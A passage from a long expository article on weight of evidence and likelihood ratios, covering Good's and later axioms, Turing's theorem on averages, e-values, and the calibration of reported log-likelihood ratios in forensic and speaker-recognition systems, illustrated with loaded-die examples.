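where the middle step multiplies top and bottom by e^(-W/2). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises steadily from -1 to 1. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure therefore puts any two pieces of evidence in the same order as the weight of evidence, and satisfies Good's first two premises. It is not additive. One six scores 1/3 and two sixes score 3/5, so the second six appears to add less than the first. Strong evidence crowds together near the top of the scale, with 0.980 for a factor of 100 and 0.998 for a factor of 1,000. In return, proof has the finite value 1, where the logarithm is infinite.

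### What the later axioms settle

Good's argument relies on continuity, but in an urn with known contents only finitely many probabilities exist, so a theorem about functions on a continuous range does not obviously apply. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern raised this objection in 1999 to a similar derivation of the likelihood ratio by David Heckerman, and the philosopher Branden Fitelson extended it to Good's.

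Crupi, Chater and Tentori (2013), in *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures*, removed the need to assume continuity. They assumed that support depends only on the probabilities of the hypothesis, the evidence and their combinations, and that of two pieces of evidence, the one that leaves a hypothesis more probable supports it more. Under their third axiom, modularity, if two pieces of evidence are independent under H1 and under H2, learning one must not change how much the other supports H1.

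If support depended on the overall probability of the evidence, as well as on the likelihood ratio and the initial probability, one could construct two observations that leave H1 equally probable but support it unequally, which the second axiom forbids. If support depended on the initial probability, an independent piece of evidence could change that probability and so change the support from the next piece, which modularity forbids. So support can depend only on the likelihood ratio. This result fixes the order of support but not the scale, so deriving the logarithm still requires Good's additivity assumption.

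The ratio P(H1 | E)/P(H1) fails modularity. Starting from even odds, a first six gives a ratio of 1.33 and a second gives 1.2, although the rolls are independent under each hypothesis. But if the law of likelihood replaces modularity, the same proof singles out this ratio instead. The law says that evidence supports one hypothesis more than another exactly when the evidence is more probable under the first hypothesis.

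The two principles can conflict when there are three hypotheses. Suppose a die has a 10 per cent chance of being loaded by Ann, a 60 per cent chance of being loaded by Bob and a 30 per cent chance of being fair, and that both loaded dice show a six one third of the time. After a six, the probabilities of "Ann" and "Bob" both rise by a factor of 1.18. The Bayes factor against everything else, however, is 1.2 for "Ann" and 1.6 for "Bob". "Ann" gains less support by this measure because its most probable alternative is "Bob", which predicted the six equally well. With only two hypotheses, one of which must be true, the principles no longer conflict, because the likelihood ratio satisfies both. The probability ratio still fails modularity.

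Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, found the same choice of measures in a different proof. The philosopher Peter Milne had argued in 1996 that the logarithm of P(H1 | E)/P(H1) is "the one true measure of confirmation". Huber replaced the overall probability of the evidence in Milne's conditions with its probability if the hypothesis is false, and the same mathematics produced the log-likelihood ratio. He concluded that such proofs describe what a measure depends on but cannot show what we ought to take into account. The philosopher James Joyce had already suggested that both measures are legitimate, but for different questions. On that view, Good's argument is conclusive only for someone who wants a quantity that updates the initial probability without depending on it. A witness or a laboratory reporting to strangers has good reason to want such a quantity.

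*Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* (2014) reaches the logarithm by another route, through the errors in our probabilities. Nobody can tell a 75 per cent chance of rain from a 74 per cent one. If differences between values of support are to mean anything, a small error should have the same effect wherever it occurs. The answer then depends on what counts as a small error:

- If an error of 0.05 is equally small at every probability, the result is the difference measure. But 0.05 is huge beside a probability of 0.00001.
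- If errors are proportional to the probability p, the result is the logarithm of the probability ratio. But a 20 per cent error at 0.9 takes the probability above 1, and errors in a hypothesis and in its negation get different treatment.
- If errors are proportional to p(1-p), the result is the log-likelihood ratio. An error of 0.025 at one half and an error of 0.001 at one hundredth both change the log-odds by about 0.1 nats.

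The argument gives a reason to treat log-odds as a natural scale, but it shows only that if any measure has meaningful differences, it is this one. Possibly no measure has them.

Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez preferred a measure they called Z, which is a more serious rival than the plain difference. It is the rise in probability as a share of the largest possible rise, or the fall as a share of the largest possible fall. They liked its symmetry. Suppose one device reports whether a playing card is an ace and another reports whether it is a face card, each with 95 per cent accuracy. A report of an ace and a report of a face card are evidence against each other, and they saw no reason for either to be the stronger evidence. If the devices err independently, Z is -0.47 both ways, but the weights of evidence are -3.4 and -3.0 decibans.

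The drawback of this symmetry is that Z depends on the initial probability. A six gives Z values of 0.01, 0.33 and 0.47 for the three initial probabilities in the table above.

Crupi and colleagues also compared the measures with people's judgements. Each of 26 participants saw ten balls drawn without replacement from one of two urns, chosen at random. One urn held 30 black and 10 white balls, and the other held 15 black and 25 white. After each draw, participants judged its impact on both hypotheses about the urn. The average correlation with these judgements was about 0.77 for Z, 0.75 for the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, 0.58 for the difference and 0.50 for the final probability. Participants evidently distinguished the effect of a draw from the resulting probability. The experiment hardly separates Z from the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, since the two are equal whenever the initial odds are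 even, as they were before the first draw. A close match to untrained judgement also does not make a measure a standard for correct reasoning.

Some critics doubt that any single number can measure evidence. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who had stated the law of likelihood in 1965, argued in 1972 that a likelihood ratio of a given size does not represent the same degree of evidence in every application. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, agreed but thought that adjusting the ratio could remove the problem. A Bayesian can answer that a likelihood ratio of 20 always multiplies the odds by 20, but someone who rejects initial odds cannot give this answer.

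Good's premises also assume that people have numerical probabilities. Good thought that ranges of probability were more fundamental, and used exact values for simplicity. *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism* considers people who can only rank probabilities, judging for example that A given B is more likely than C given D. The law of likelihood has a counterpart for such people, but the claim that the likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence has no plausible counterpart.

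Forensic statisticians have nevertheless used this literature. In *The Bayes' factor*, Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021) drew on conditions from confirmation theory to argue for the Bayes factor over phrases such as "consistent with" and "could have come from".

### Seidenfeld's two trials

When Good presented his survey, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld asked how anyone was supposed to use a weight of evidence. He gave an example in which one natural use fails, which is to add a belief when the new evidence for it is strong enough.

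Two trials each result in 0 or 1. Both results are 1 with probability 0.05, both are 0 with probability 0.05, and they differ with probability 0.9, split equally between the two orders. The evidence is that the first trial gave 1. One hypothesis is that both trials gave 1, and another is that the second trial gave 1, each compared with its own negation. Given that the first trial gave 1, the two hypotheses are equivalent, so we cannot reasonably believe one and doubt the other.

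| Hypothesis | Initial odds | Factor | Final odds | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trials gave 1 | 1/19 | 19/9 | 1/9 | 3.2 |
| The second trial gave 1 | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 | -9.5 |

The same observation favours one hypothesis and counts against the other. Seidenfeld concluded that if weight measured the reason for adding a belief, the observation would be evidence both for and against the same belief.

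Good replied that the hypotheses were not equivalent before the observation and had different initial odds. The observation raised the odds of one from 1/19 to 1/9 and lowered the odds of the other from 1 to 1/9, so the final odds agree, as they should. He thought Seidenfeld had confused the weight of the observation with its weight for someone who already knows it. For that person the weight is zero for both hypotheses, and counting the observation again would be like doubling the evidence.

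The reply successfully defends the arithmetic, but it involves conceding that we cannot decide what to believe from the weight of evidence alone, because the weight measures a change in log-odds. The first hypothesis, for example, gained 3.2 decibans, but the odds are still 9 to 1 against it. Good answered the original question by saying that we add the weight to the initial log-odds, then combine the final odds with the values of the possible outcomes to make a decision.

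### Keynes's weight of argument

Seidenfeld also raised Keynes's use of "weight" to mean the amount of evidence, which grows even when the new evidence is unfavourable. Keynes argued that the added evidence gives the conclusion a more substantial basis, though he thought we could compare the weights of two arguments only in certain cases. In his metaphor, weight is the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability depends on the difference between them.

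Good called Keynes's idea "a crummy concept" compared with his own. He said that putting all the evidence in one pan of the scale was like interpreting weight of evidence as the weight of the documents on which it is printed. He noted that Keynes was unsure how much importance to attach to the idea. If people insisted on a number, Good suggested adding the absolute values of the separate weights of evidence. For six sixes in twelve throws, the sum is 18.1 + 5.8 = 23.9 decibans, while the net weight is 12.2.

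Good's number depends on how we divide the evidence. A six and another face contribute 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0 decibans to the sum if we count them separately, but 2.0 if we report them as a single result, which has a factor of 1.6. The balance is 2.0 decibans in both cases.

Whether the amount of evidence matters depends on the hypotheses. When we choose between a die loaded to a known degree and a fair one, the final odds contain everything relevant from the earlier throws. Even odds after forty throws are equivalent to even odds before any, and another six adds 3 decibans in either case. Peirce's bag of beans is different because its mixture is unknown. If every mixture is equally probable at the start, drawing one black and one white bean leaves the chance that the hidden bean is black at one half, and another black bean raises it to 60 per cent. After 1,000 of each, another black bean raises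 it from 50 to only 50.02 per cent. The probability before the extra draw is one half in both cases, but it is much more stable in the second, which is the kind of difference Keynes noticed.

Keynes returned to the distinction in his *General Theory* (1936). *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) discusses a footnote there in which he explained that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable" and referred readers to his earlier chapter on weight.

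Seidenfeld thought Keynes had been looking for a rule for when to stop gathering evidence and act, and doubted that either notion of weight could supply one. Good partly agreed. He described weight of evidence as a "quasiutility", a useful but incomplete substitute for the value of an experiment. A judge who puts the odds of guilt or innocence at a million to one stops the case because further evidence is not worth the time, even though the expected weight of that evidence is still positive.

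### Composite hypotheses

Good assumed that P(E | H1) is a definite number. The statistician Herman Rubin objected that it is not when H1 is composite. Good accepted this for non-Bayesian statistics, but a Bayesian can assign a probability to each component of H1 and average over them. Rubin also noted that weights add without conditional corrections only when the pieces of evidence are independent under both hypotheses, which usually requires both to be simple.

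The proof of Good's theorem on averages takes two lines. Suppose that H1 has components A and B, with probabilities p and 1-p given H1. Then

P(E | H1) = p × P(E | A) + (1-p) × P(E | B)

and dividing by P(E | H2) makes the factor for H1 the same average of the factors for A and B. In Good's list of theorems, Turing's special case is the one in which B predicts the evidence exactly as H2 does. The factor for B is then 1, and if the factor for A is f, the factor for H1 is

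pf + 1 - p

Suppose that H1 is "the die comes from a suspect factory", and that one in ten of the factory's dice is loaded and the rest are fair. Six sixes in twelve throws give a factor of 16.8, or 12.2 decibans, for a loaded die, but only 0.1 × 16.8 + 0.9 = 2.6, or 4.1 decibans, for the factory. However few sixes appear, the factor for the factory cannot fall below 0.9, or about -0.5 decibans, because nine in ten of its dice are fair.

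If H2 is the composite hypothesis, the same division shows that we must average the reciprocals of the factors. Let H1 be the usual loaded die, and suppose that under H2 the die's probability of showing a six is equally likely to be 1/6 or 1/12. The factors for a six are then 2 and 4. Their reciprocals average 3/8, so the combined factor is 8/3, or about 2.67, whereas averaging the factors themselves would give 3.

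Averaging over components also explains why the single number needs exactly two hypotheses. Suppose a die is mildly loaded, heavily loaded or fair. "Not mildly loaded" is then a mixture of the other two, and its proportions change with every throw, so the separate weights no longer add. In his 2003 textbook, the physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the additive form worked only for two hypotheses. Noé and colleagues agreed for log-ratios treated separately, but they recovered the addition by keeping all the log-ratios together in a vector. If the mild die shows a six one third of the time and the heavy die half the time, a six favours them over the fair die by 3.0 and 4.8 decibans. Adding this pair to the pair of initial log-odds gives the final pair. Noé and colleagues used different but equivalent coordinates, one fewer than the number of hypotheses. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014)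 instead gives each hypothesis a share of a total weight of 1. This handles any number of hypotheses, but the shares do not add from one observation to the next.

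## The likelihood ratio of a likelihood ratio

Suppose that a laboratory throws the die twelve times and sends us only the likelihood ratio, 16.8, as evidence. The laboratory would send this number only if it had thrown six sixes, which are 16.8 times as probable with the loaded die as with the fair one. The likelihood ratio of receiving the number 16.8 is therefore also 16.8. Every likelihood ratio computed from the correct probabilities has this property, and most of the general rules about weight of evidence follow from it.

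### Grouping the outcomes

Two throws of the die show why. If we record only whether each throw is a six, there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability if loaded | Probability if fair | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, six | 4/36 | 1/36 | 4 |
| Six, other | 8/36 | 5/36 | 1.6 |
| Other, six | 8/36 | 5/36 | 1.6 |
| Other, other | 16/36 | 25/36 | 0.64 |

Two outcomes have a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Their total probability is 16/36 for the loaded die and 10/36 for the fair one, and the ratio of these totals is also 1.6.

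The general proof is just as short. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic Identification*, wrote it out because they knew of no explicit reference for it. Take all the outcomes e that share one likelihood ratio x. Each of them satisfies P(e | H1) = x × P(e | H2). Adding these equations gives

P(LR = x | H1) = x × P(LR = x | H2)

because x is the same in every term and comes outside the sum. This property is idempotence, the mathematical word for an operation that changes nothing when we repeat it.

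For a log-likelihood ratio l the same statement is

f1(l) = e^l × f2(l)

where f1 and f2 are the distributions of l under H1 and H2. If l can take any value on a continuous range, f1 and f2 are probability densities. Changing from LR to LLR rescales both densities by the same amount, so their ratio survives.

The LLR's distribution under one hypothesis therefore determines its distribution under the other. A fair die gives an LLR of 0.693 with probability 1/6 and -0.223 with probability 5/6. Multiplying these probabilities by the corresponding likelihood ratios, 2 and 4/5, gives 1/3 and 2/3, which are the probabilities for the loaded die. The constraint also rules out some distributions. For example, no test can produce a true LLR of exactly 3 in a tenth of H2 cases, because it would then have to produce that value in 201 per cent of H1 cases.

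The constraint applies when doctors choose a threshold for a diagnostic test. Lowering the threshold slightly catches more patients with the disease but raises more false alarms. The increase in the share of ill people who test positive, divided by the increase in the share of healthy people who do, is the likelihood ratio at that threshold. The tutorial for wevid, a software package for evaluating such tests, uses this to get the likelihood ratio from the slope of the curve that plots the share of ill people who test positive against the share of healthy people who do.

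### Where the phrase comes from

Good included the property in his 1965 list of theorems, stating in symbols that the weight of evidence from a weight of evidence is that same weight, and credited it to Turing. Engineers say "the LLR of the LLR is the LLR", a wording that Noé and colleagues trace to the theory of signal detectability and to a 1966 work by Theodore Birdsall.

That theory began in the 1950s in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Birdsall and Wesley Peterson wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors. A detector must decide whether a received waveform contains a signal or only noise. In the classical theory that Peterson, Birdsall and William Fox published in 1954, the best detector for a fixed observation computes the likelihood ratio. An operator who sees only the detector's output has to treat that output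 as the observation, so it is natural to ask about the likelihood ratio of a likelihood ratio.

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) popularized the phrase in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*. They used it to define calibration, because a ratio computed from a mistaken model may not equal its own likelihood ratio, as the true ratio always does.

### What the ratio keeps

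Once we know the likelihood ratio, the rest of the observation gives no further evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose two throws gave a ratio of 1.6, which means that exactly one of them was a six. The six came first with probability 1/2 whether the die is loaded or fair, so learning which throw it was has zero weight. The same holds for any group of outcomes that share one ratio x. Their probabilities under H1 are x times their probabilities under H2, and the factor x cancels when we divide by the total for the group, so the probabilities within the group are the same under both hypotheses.

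The final odds depend on the observation only through its likelihood ratio, so someone who learns only the ratio reaches the same final odds as someone who starts from the same initial odds and sees the whole observation. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer used the property to prove idempotence, which means that the likelihood ratio of a likelihood ratio is the ratio itself. Both people have the same initial and final odds, so dividing final by initial odds gives the same likelihood ratio for each. Good suggested that a sufficient summary might be what a court means by "the whole truth", though he added that a witness could only ever manage an approximation.

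A summary loses information when it merges outcomes with different likelihood ratios. Suppose the laboratory reports only whether the two throws included a six. "At least one six" has a probability of 20/36 for the loaded die and 11/36 for the fair one, a ratio of 1.82. This is a true likelihood ratio for the vaguer report, and it lies between the ratios of 4 for two sixes and 1.6 for exactly one. But when the die is loaded, the vaguer report provides 0.58 decibans on average, compared with 0.71 for the full record.

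Sufficiency also applies only to the two hypotheses in question. A two and a five both have a ratio of 4/5 if the loaded die shows its other five faces equally often, so anyone who later suspects that the die favours fives will need the original record. The ratio contains only the information the model extracted from the data. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer point out that a speaker-recognition system usually reduces two recordings to a single score before it computes a ratio, and a more elaborate model might have extracted more from the sound.

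### Turing's theorem on averages

If H2 is true, the average likelihood ratio in favour of H1 is exactly 1. Turing found this in 1940 or 1941, and Wald noticed it independently. To calculate the average, we multiply each ratio by the probability of its outcome under H2:

sum of P(e | H2) × P(e | H1)/P(e | H2) = sum of P(e | H1) = 1

For one throw of a fair die, the average likelihood ratio is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. Good recommended using the theorem to check the calculation of a Bayes factor.

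The cancellation requires every outcome that is possible under H1 to be possible under H2. If the loaded die balanced on its edge with probability 1/10 and a fair die never did, the average under H2 would be 9/10 instead of 1, because it would leave out the edge outcome.

The likelihood ratio in favor of a false hypothesis averages 1, even though it is usually below 1. A fair die, for example, gives a ratio of 4/5 five times out of six. The ratio can't fall below zero but has no fixed upper limit, so a few large values balance many small ones.

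The proof also shows that each outcome contributes exactly its probability under H1 to the average. In twelve throws of a fair die, the median factor is 0.43. A fair die gives four or more sixes in only 12.5 per cent of such runs, but the loaded die does so in 61 per cent, so these runs supply 61 per cent of the average. In a hundred throws of a fair die, the typical factor is about 1/1,100. Runs with at least 30 sixes supply 79 per cent of the average, although a fair die produces only about one such run in 1,500.

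DNA matching is an extreme case. Suppose that one unrelated person in a million shares the profile found at a crime scene, and that the laboratory makes no mistakes. The person who left the trace always matches, so a match has a likelihood ratio of a million and a mismatch has a ratio of zero. Among unrelated people, 999,999 in a million get zero and one gets a million. Slooten and Meester conclude more generally that as chance matches become rarer, they must also become stronger evidence.

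They turned the theorem into a practical check on searches for an offender's relatives in a DNA database. The laboratory computes a likelihood ratio for each person, comparing "this is the offender's sibling" with "this person is unrelated". If the database contains no relative, the expected sum of the ratios is the number of people in it. Simulated searches of 100,000 people, using ten locations on the genome, agreed well with this on average. When the total is close to the size of the database, investigators have no strong indication that a sibling is there, even if one person accounts for most of the total. This follows from Good's rule for composite hypotheses. If everyone in the database is equally likely to be the sibling, the factor for "the sibling is in the database" is the average of the individual ratios, which is then close to 1.

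### Good's moment identity

Good generalized Turing's result. For any function ψ of the likelihood ratio,

E[ψ(LR) | H1] = E[LR × ψ(LR) | H2]

where E[ | ] means the average when the hypothesis after the bar is true. The reason is idempotence again, since each value of LR is LR times as probable under H1 as under H2. Choosing ψ(LR) = LR^n gives the moment identity:

E[LR^n | H1] = E[LR^(n+1) | H2]

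Turing's theorem is the case n = 0. With n = 1, the loaded die gives an average factor of 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 4/5 = 1.2. The average squared factor for the fair die is 1/6 × 4 + 5/6 × 16/25, which is also 1.2. Since the average factor for the fair die is 1, the variance of the factor is 1.2 - 1 = 0.2. In general, the average factor when H1 is true exceeds 1 by the variance of the factor when H1 is false. An experiment expected to produce large factors for a true hypothesis must therefore also produce widely scattered factors for a false one.

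The identity also holds for negative and fractional powers. With n = -1, the average of 1/LR is 1 when H1 is true, provided that every outcome possible under H2 is also possible under H1. For the loaded die, the average is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 5/4 = 1. The condition fails in the DNA example because the person who left the trace cannot mismatch, so the average of 1/LR is one in a million.

### How often strong evidence misleads

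If H2 is true, the chance of getting a likelihood ratio of k or more is at most 1/k. Good first heard of this bound from G. C. Wall in 1949. All the outcomes with a ratio of at least k are at least k times as probable under H1 as under H2, so

P(LR ≥ k | H2) ≤ P(LR ≥ k | H1)/k ≤ 1/k

In one throw of a fair die, the chance of a ratio of 2 is 1/6. The simple bound is 1/2. The middle expression gives (1/3)/2 = 1/6, which is exact because only one outcome is involved. For a ratio of at least 16.8 in twelve throws, the simple bound is 6 per cent, the middle expression gives 1.06 per cent and the true figure is 0.79 per cent. The simple bound is usually loose, but it is exact for a DNA match, where an unrelated person has a one in a million chance of getting a ratio of a million.

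The statistician Richard Royall called this a universal bound, and *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) quotes his summary that "strong evidence cannot be misleading very often". The bound limits how often a ratio of 100 turns up when H2 is true. The probability of H2 after such a ratio has turned up still depends on the initial odds, so it need not be 1 per cent.

The bound applies to each comparison separately, so a search of 100,000 unrelated people can produce, on average, up to 100 ratios of 1,000 or more. Slooten and Meester simulated siblings for a set of artificial offenders and ranked each sibling against the people in the Dutch national DNA database. The true sibling had the highest ratio only 31 per cent of the time and was in the top ten about 52 per cent.

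### The expected weight for the truth

Although the average factor for a false hypothesis is 1, its average logarithm is negative, and the average weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative. The proof uses the fact that ln x is at most x - 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = 1/LR and averaging under H1 gives

E[-ln LR | H1] ≤ E[1/LR | H1] - 1 ≤ 0

so the average of ln LR is zero or more. It is zero only if every possible outcome has a ratio of 1, in which case the experiment is irrelevant. On one throw, the average is 0.082 nats for the loaded die and -0.070 nats for the fair one, the same 0.36 and -0.31 decibans that gave the expected length of a sequential test.

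Good noticed in 1948 that when an experiment has only two outcomes, the larger average belongs to the hypothesis that is less likely, when true, to produce the outcome favouring it. The loaded die shows a six, which favours "loaded", with probability 1/3, while the fair die shows something else, which favours "fair", with probability 5/6. The average weight for "loaded" when the die is loaded is therefore larger than the average weight for "fair" when the die is fair. If the two probabilities were equal, the averages would be equal.

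Physicists already knew the inequality as algebra, and Josiah Willard Gibbs had used it in statistical mechanics in 1902. Good still credited Turing, because Turing saw what it meant for inference. Looking at new evidence can be expected to move us towards the truth, if looking takes no money or effort. Good later qualified this by noting that gathering evidence is always beneficial in expectation by the gatherer's own probabilities, but that someone with different probabilities may expect it to do harm.

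Statisticians now call the expected weight of evidence the Kullback-Leibler divergence of one distribution from the other. By idempotence, the divergence is the same whether we calculate it from the distributions of the original observations or from those of their likelihood ratios.

### From sequential tests to e-values

In a series of independent throws, the average factor from the next throw is 1 under H2, whatever has happened so far. The running product of the factors therefore neither rises nor falls on average, like a gambler's capital in a fair game. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Jean Ville, who brought martingales into probability theory in his 1939 thesis, proved that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k. The 1/k bound therefore still holds for an experimenter who watches the running product and stops as soon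 as it is high enough.

This is the same guarantee that Turing's upper threshold gave. Wald published his version in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). According to *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), he was in effect using martingales but had to derive many of the results he needed from scratch. Wald and Wolfowitz then proved that no test with error rates as low as his needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

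Since about 2020, statisticians have built a wider theory on the average of 1. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) defines an e-variable for a hypothesis as a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Its observed value is called an e-value, and a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. The 1/k bound also applies to e-variables, because a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 can't reach k more than 1/k of the time.

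An e-value is also the result of a bet. Suppose someone who doubts the die is fair pays $1 for a ticket that returns $2 on a six and 80 cents on anything else. If the die is fair, the ticket returns $1 on average. If the die is loaded, it returns $1.20 on average. A gambler who starts with $1, reinvests everything and sees six sixes in twelve throws ends with $16.78, which equals the likelihood ratio. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, stress that later researchers can continue the betting. A team that finds another team's result promising can collect new data and multiply the two e-values, even though the first result prompted the second study.

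The gambler's theory of the loaded die may be wrong. The analyst who believes the die shows a six half the time would buy a ticket that returns $3 on a six and 60 cents otherwise. If the die is fair, this ticket also returns exactly $1 on average. Conversely, any ticket that returns exactly $1 on average under the fair die is a likelihood ratio for some rival hypothesis, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains. Multiplying each return by the fair die's probability of that outcome gives the rival's probability. For a six, this is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, as the analyst believes.

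A wrong theory still slows the growth of the analyst's capital when the die is loaded as originally described. The capital typically grows by 0.026 nats a throw, compared with 0.082 for the correct theory. After a hundred throws, $1 typically becomes about $13 instead of about $3,700. Ramdas and Wang call the expected logarithm of an e-value its e-power. When the bet comes from the correct H1, the e-power is Turing's expected weight of evidence, and no other bet against a simple H2 has a higher e-power.

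A large e-value counts against H2 without necessarily supporting any particular alternative hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a file supposedly containing the results of fair coin tosses. If a standard compression program shortens it by 20 bits, the e-value against fair tosses is 2²⁰, about a million. The program implicitly assigns a probability to every possible file, but nobody believes those probabilities describe how the file came about. Small e-values can be even less informative, because a ticket that always returns $1 is a valid bet but never provides evidence.

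E-values differ most from Bayes factors when H2 is composite. In the earlier example, H2 says the die is equally likely to be fair or to show a six 1/12 of the time. The Bayes factor for the usual loaded die is 8/3 for a six and 16/21 for any other face. Its average is 1 over both versions of H2, but 1.08 if the die is fair and 0.92 if it is the other version. The Bayes factor is therefore not an e-value, because someone betting at these returns would make money on average if the die were fair, even though H2 would be true. One remedy is to bet separately against each version and report the smaller return, which is 2 for a six and 8/11 for any other face. The average is then 0.94 for the fair die and 0.83 for the other, so it stays below 1 whichever version is true, but the evidence is weaker when the die is loaded.

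## Calibration of a reported log-likelihood ratio

A reported likelihood ratio is its own likelihood ratio only if the probabilities used to calculate it are correct. Suppose the laboratory that throws the die twelve times wrongly thinks that a loaded die shows a six half the time. After six sixes, it reports a likelihood ratio of 34 instead of 16.8. But it reports 34 only when it has seen six sixes, and a loaded die produces six sixes 16.8 times as often as a fair one. The likelihood ratio of a report of 34 is therefore 16.8.

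| Sixes in twelve throws | Reported factor | What the report is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 2.68 |
| 5 | 6.80 | 6.71 |
| 6 | 34 | 16.8 |
| 8 | 850 | 105 |

The laboratory's report is nearly right for five sixes, too strong for six or more, and too weak for four. For three sixes, the laboratory reports a factor of 3.7 in favour of the fair die, although that result slightly favours the loaded one.

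### From rain forecasts to likelihood ratios

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, describe a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on days when it rains only 60 per cent of the time. Someone who knows this can still use the forecasts by reading 70 per cent as 60 per cent. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) similarly corrects a forecast of 0.9 to 0.5 when it rains on half of such days.

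A rain forecast gives a final probability, which combines the day's evidence with how often it rains in general, whereas a forensic laboratory reports only the strength of the evidence. We can't check the laboratory's reports by counting how often H1 turns out to be true, because that also depends on how common H1 was beforehand. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer instead compared how often a system reports each value when H1 is true with how often it reports that value when H2 is true.

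Van Leeuwen and Brümmer anticipate the objection that no system could fail the test, since every likelihood ratio computed from a model is its own likelihood ratio. A system can fail because the model's frequencies may differ from the real ones. Under the laboratory's mistaken model, a loaded die produces six sixes in 22.6 per cent of runs and a fair die in 0.66 per cent, which gives a ratio of 34. A real loaded die produces six sixes in only 11.1 per cent of runs, so the ratio should be about 17. To test a speaker-recognition system, they would run it on an independent collection of recordings whose speakers are known and check whether the reported ratios approximately match the observed ones.

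Noé and colleagues state the definition for log-likelihood ratios. A set of reported LLRs is calibrated if every value l in it satisfies

ln [f1(l)/f2(l)] = l

where f1 and f2 are the distributions that the reported values actually have under H1 and H2.

Hannig and Iyer (2021), in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*, put the same condition in terms of a juror's probabilities. They showed that an expert's likelihood ratio is calibrated for a juror exactly when the juror's own likelihood ratio for receiving that number equals the number. A juror who knows about the laboratory's mistake will treat a reported 34 as 16.8. A juror who shares the mistake will take 34 at face value, so the report is calibrated for that juror. That juror is consistent but wrong about dice, and only cases with known answers can reveal the error.

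A quick check based on Turing's theorem is whether the reported ratios average 1 when H2 is true. Hannig and Iyer point out that a calibrated system must pass this check, apart from cases with infinite ratios, but that an uncalibrated one may pass too. The laboratory's mistaken factors pass because they average exactly 1 for a fair die. The matching check on the loaded die exposes the error, because the reciprocals of the reported ratios for twelve throws average about 11 instead of 1. Hannig and Iyer add that a sample's average can change dramatically depending on whether it includes a few very large ratios.

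### Calibration at one prior and at every other

Suppose that a user starts with odds o on H1, and that these odds match how common H1 really is among the cases. The user turns each reported LLR l into a probability q, which satisfies q/(1-q) = o × e^l. These probabilities are calibrated if

P(H1 | the user gets q) = q

With o fixed, each l leads to one q and each q comes from one l. The cases where the user gets q are therefore the cases where the system reports l:

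P(H1 | l) = q

Converting both sides to odds gives

P(H1 | l)/P(H2 | l) = q/(1-q)

Bayes' rule rewrites the left side, and the definition of q rewrites the right:

o × f1(l)/f2(l) = o × e^l

Dividing by o leaves

f1(l)/f2(l) = e^l

which is the definition of calibrated LLRs. Every step also works in reverse, so calibrated probabilities at one prior and calibrated LLRs are the same property. The last line doesn't contain o. If the probabilities are calibrated at one prior, other than 0 or 1, they are therefore calibrated at every prior, provided that f1 and f2 stay the same and the user enters the right initial odds.

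Suppose a system reports a likelihood ratio of 20 in 20 per cent of H1 cases and 1 per cent of H2 cases. In a collection of 1,000 H1 cases and 1,000 H2 cases, 200 H1 cases and 10 H2 cases receive this ratio, so H1 is true in 95 per cent of the cases that receive it. In a collection of 1,000 H1 cases and 100,000 H2 cases, 200 H1 cases and 1,000 H2 cases receive it, so H1 is true in only 17 per cent. The ratio of 20 is correct for both collections, but a reported probability of 95 per cent would be far too high for the second.

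*A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer, 2021) gives this as the reason for preferring LLRs in speaker verification, where the proportion of same-speaker comparisons varies widely between uses. However, the distributions f1 and f2 also vary with what Ferrer and colleagues call conditions, such as the recording device, language, noise level and length of the speech. Changing the initial odds does not correct for these changes in the distributions.

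### A system that reports double

Let a measurement x be normally distributed with variance 1, and with mean +1 under H1 and -1 under H2. The true LLR is then 2x, which is normal with variance 4 and has mean +2 under H1 and -2 under H2. An engineer who thinks the variance is 1/2 will program the system to report 4x, which is double the true value. Counting the measurement twice, as if it were two independent measurements, would have the same effect.

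The system reports an LLR of 4 only when the true LLR is 2, so the likelihood ratio is e², or about 7 to 1, rather than the e⁴, or about 55 to 1, that the report implies. The distributions of the reported values give the same ratio. They are normal with a standard deviation of 4 and means of +4 under H1 and -4 under H2. A report of 4 is therefore at the mean of the H1 distribution and two standard deviations from the mean of the H2 distribution, where the density is e⁻² of its peak.

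| Reported LLR | Stated ratio | Actual ratio | Stated probability of H1, from even odds | How often H1 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 7.4 | 98.2% | 88% |
| 6 | 403 | 20 | 99.8% | 95% |
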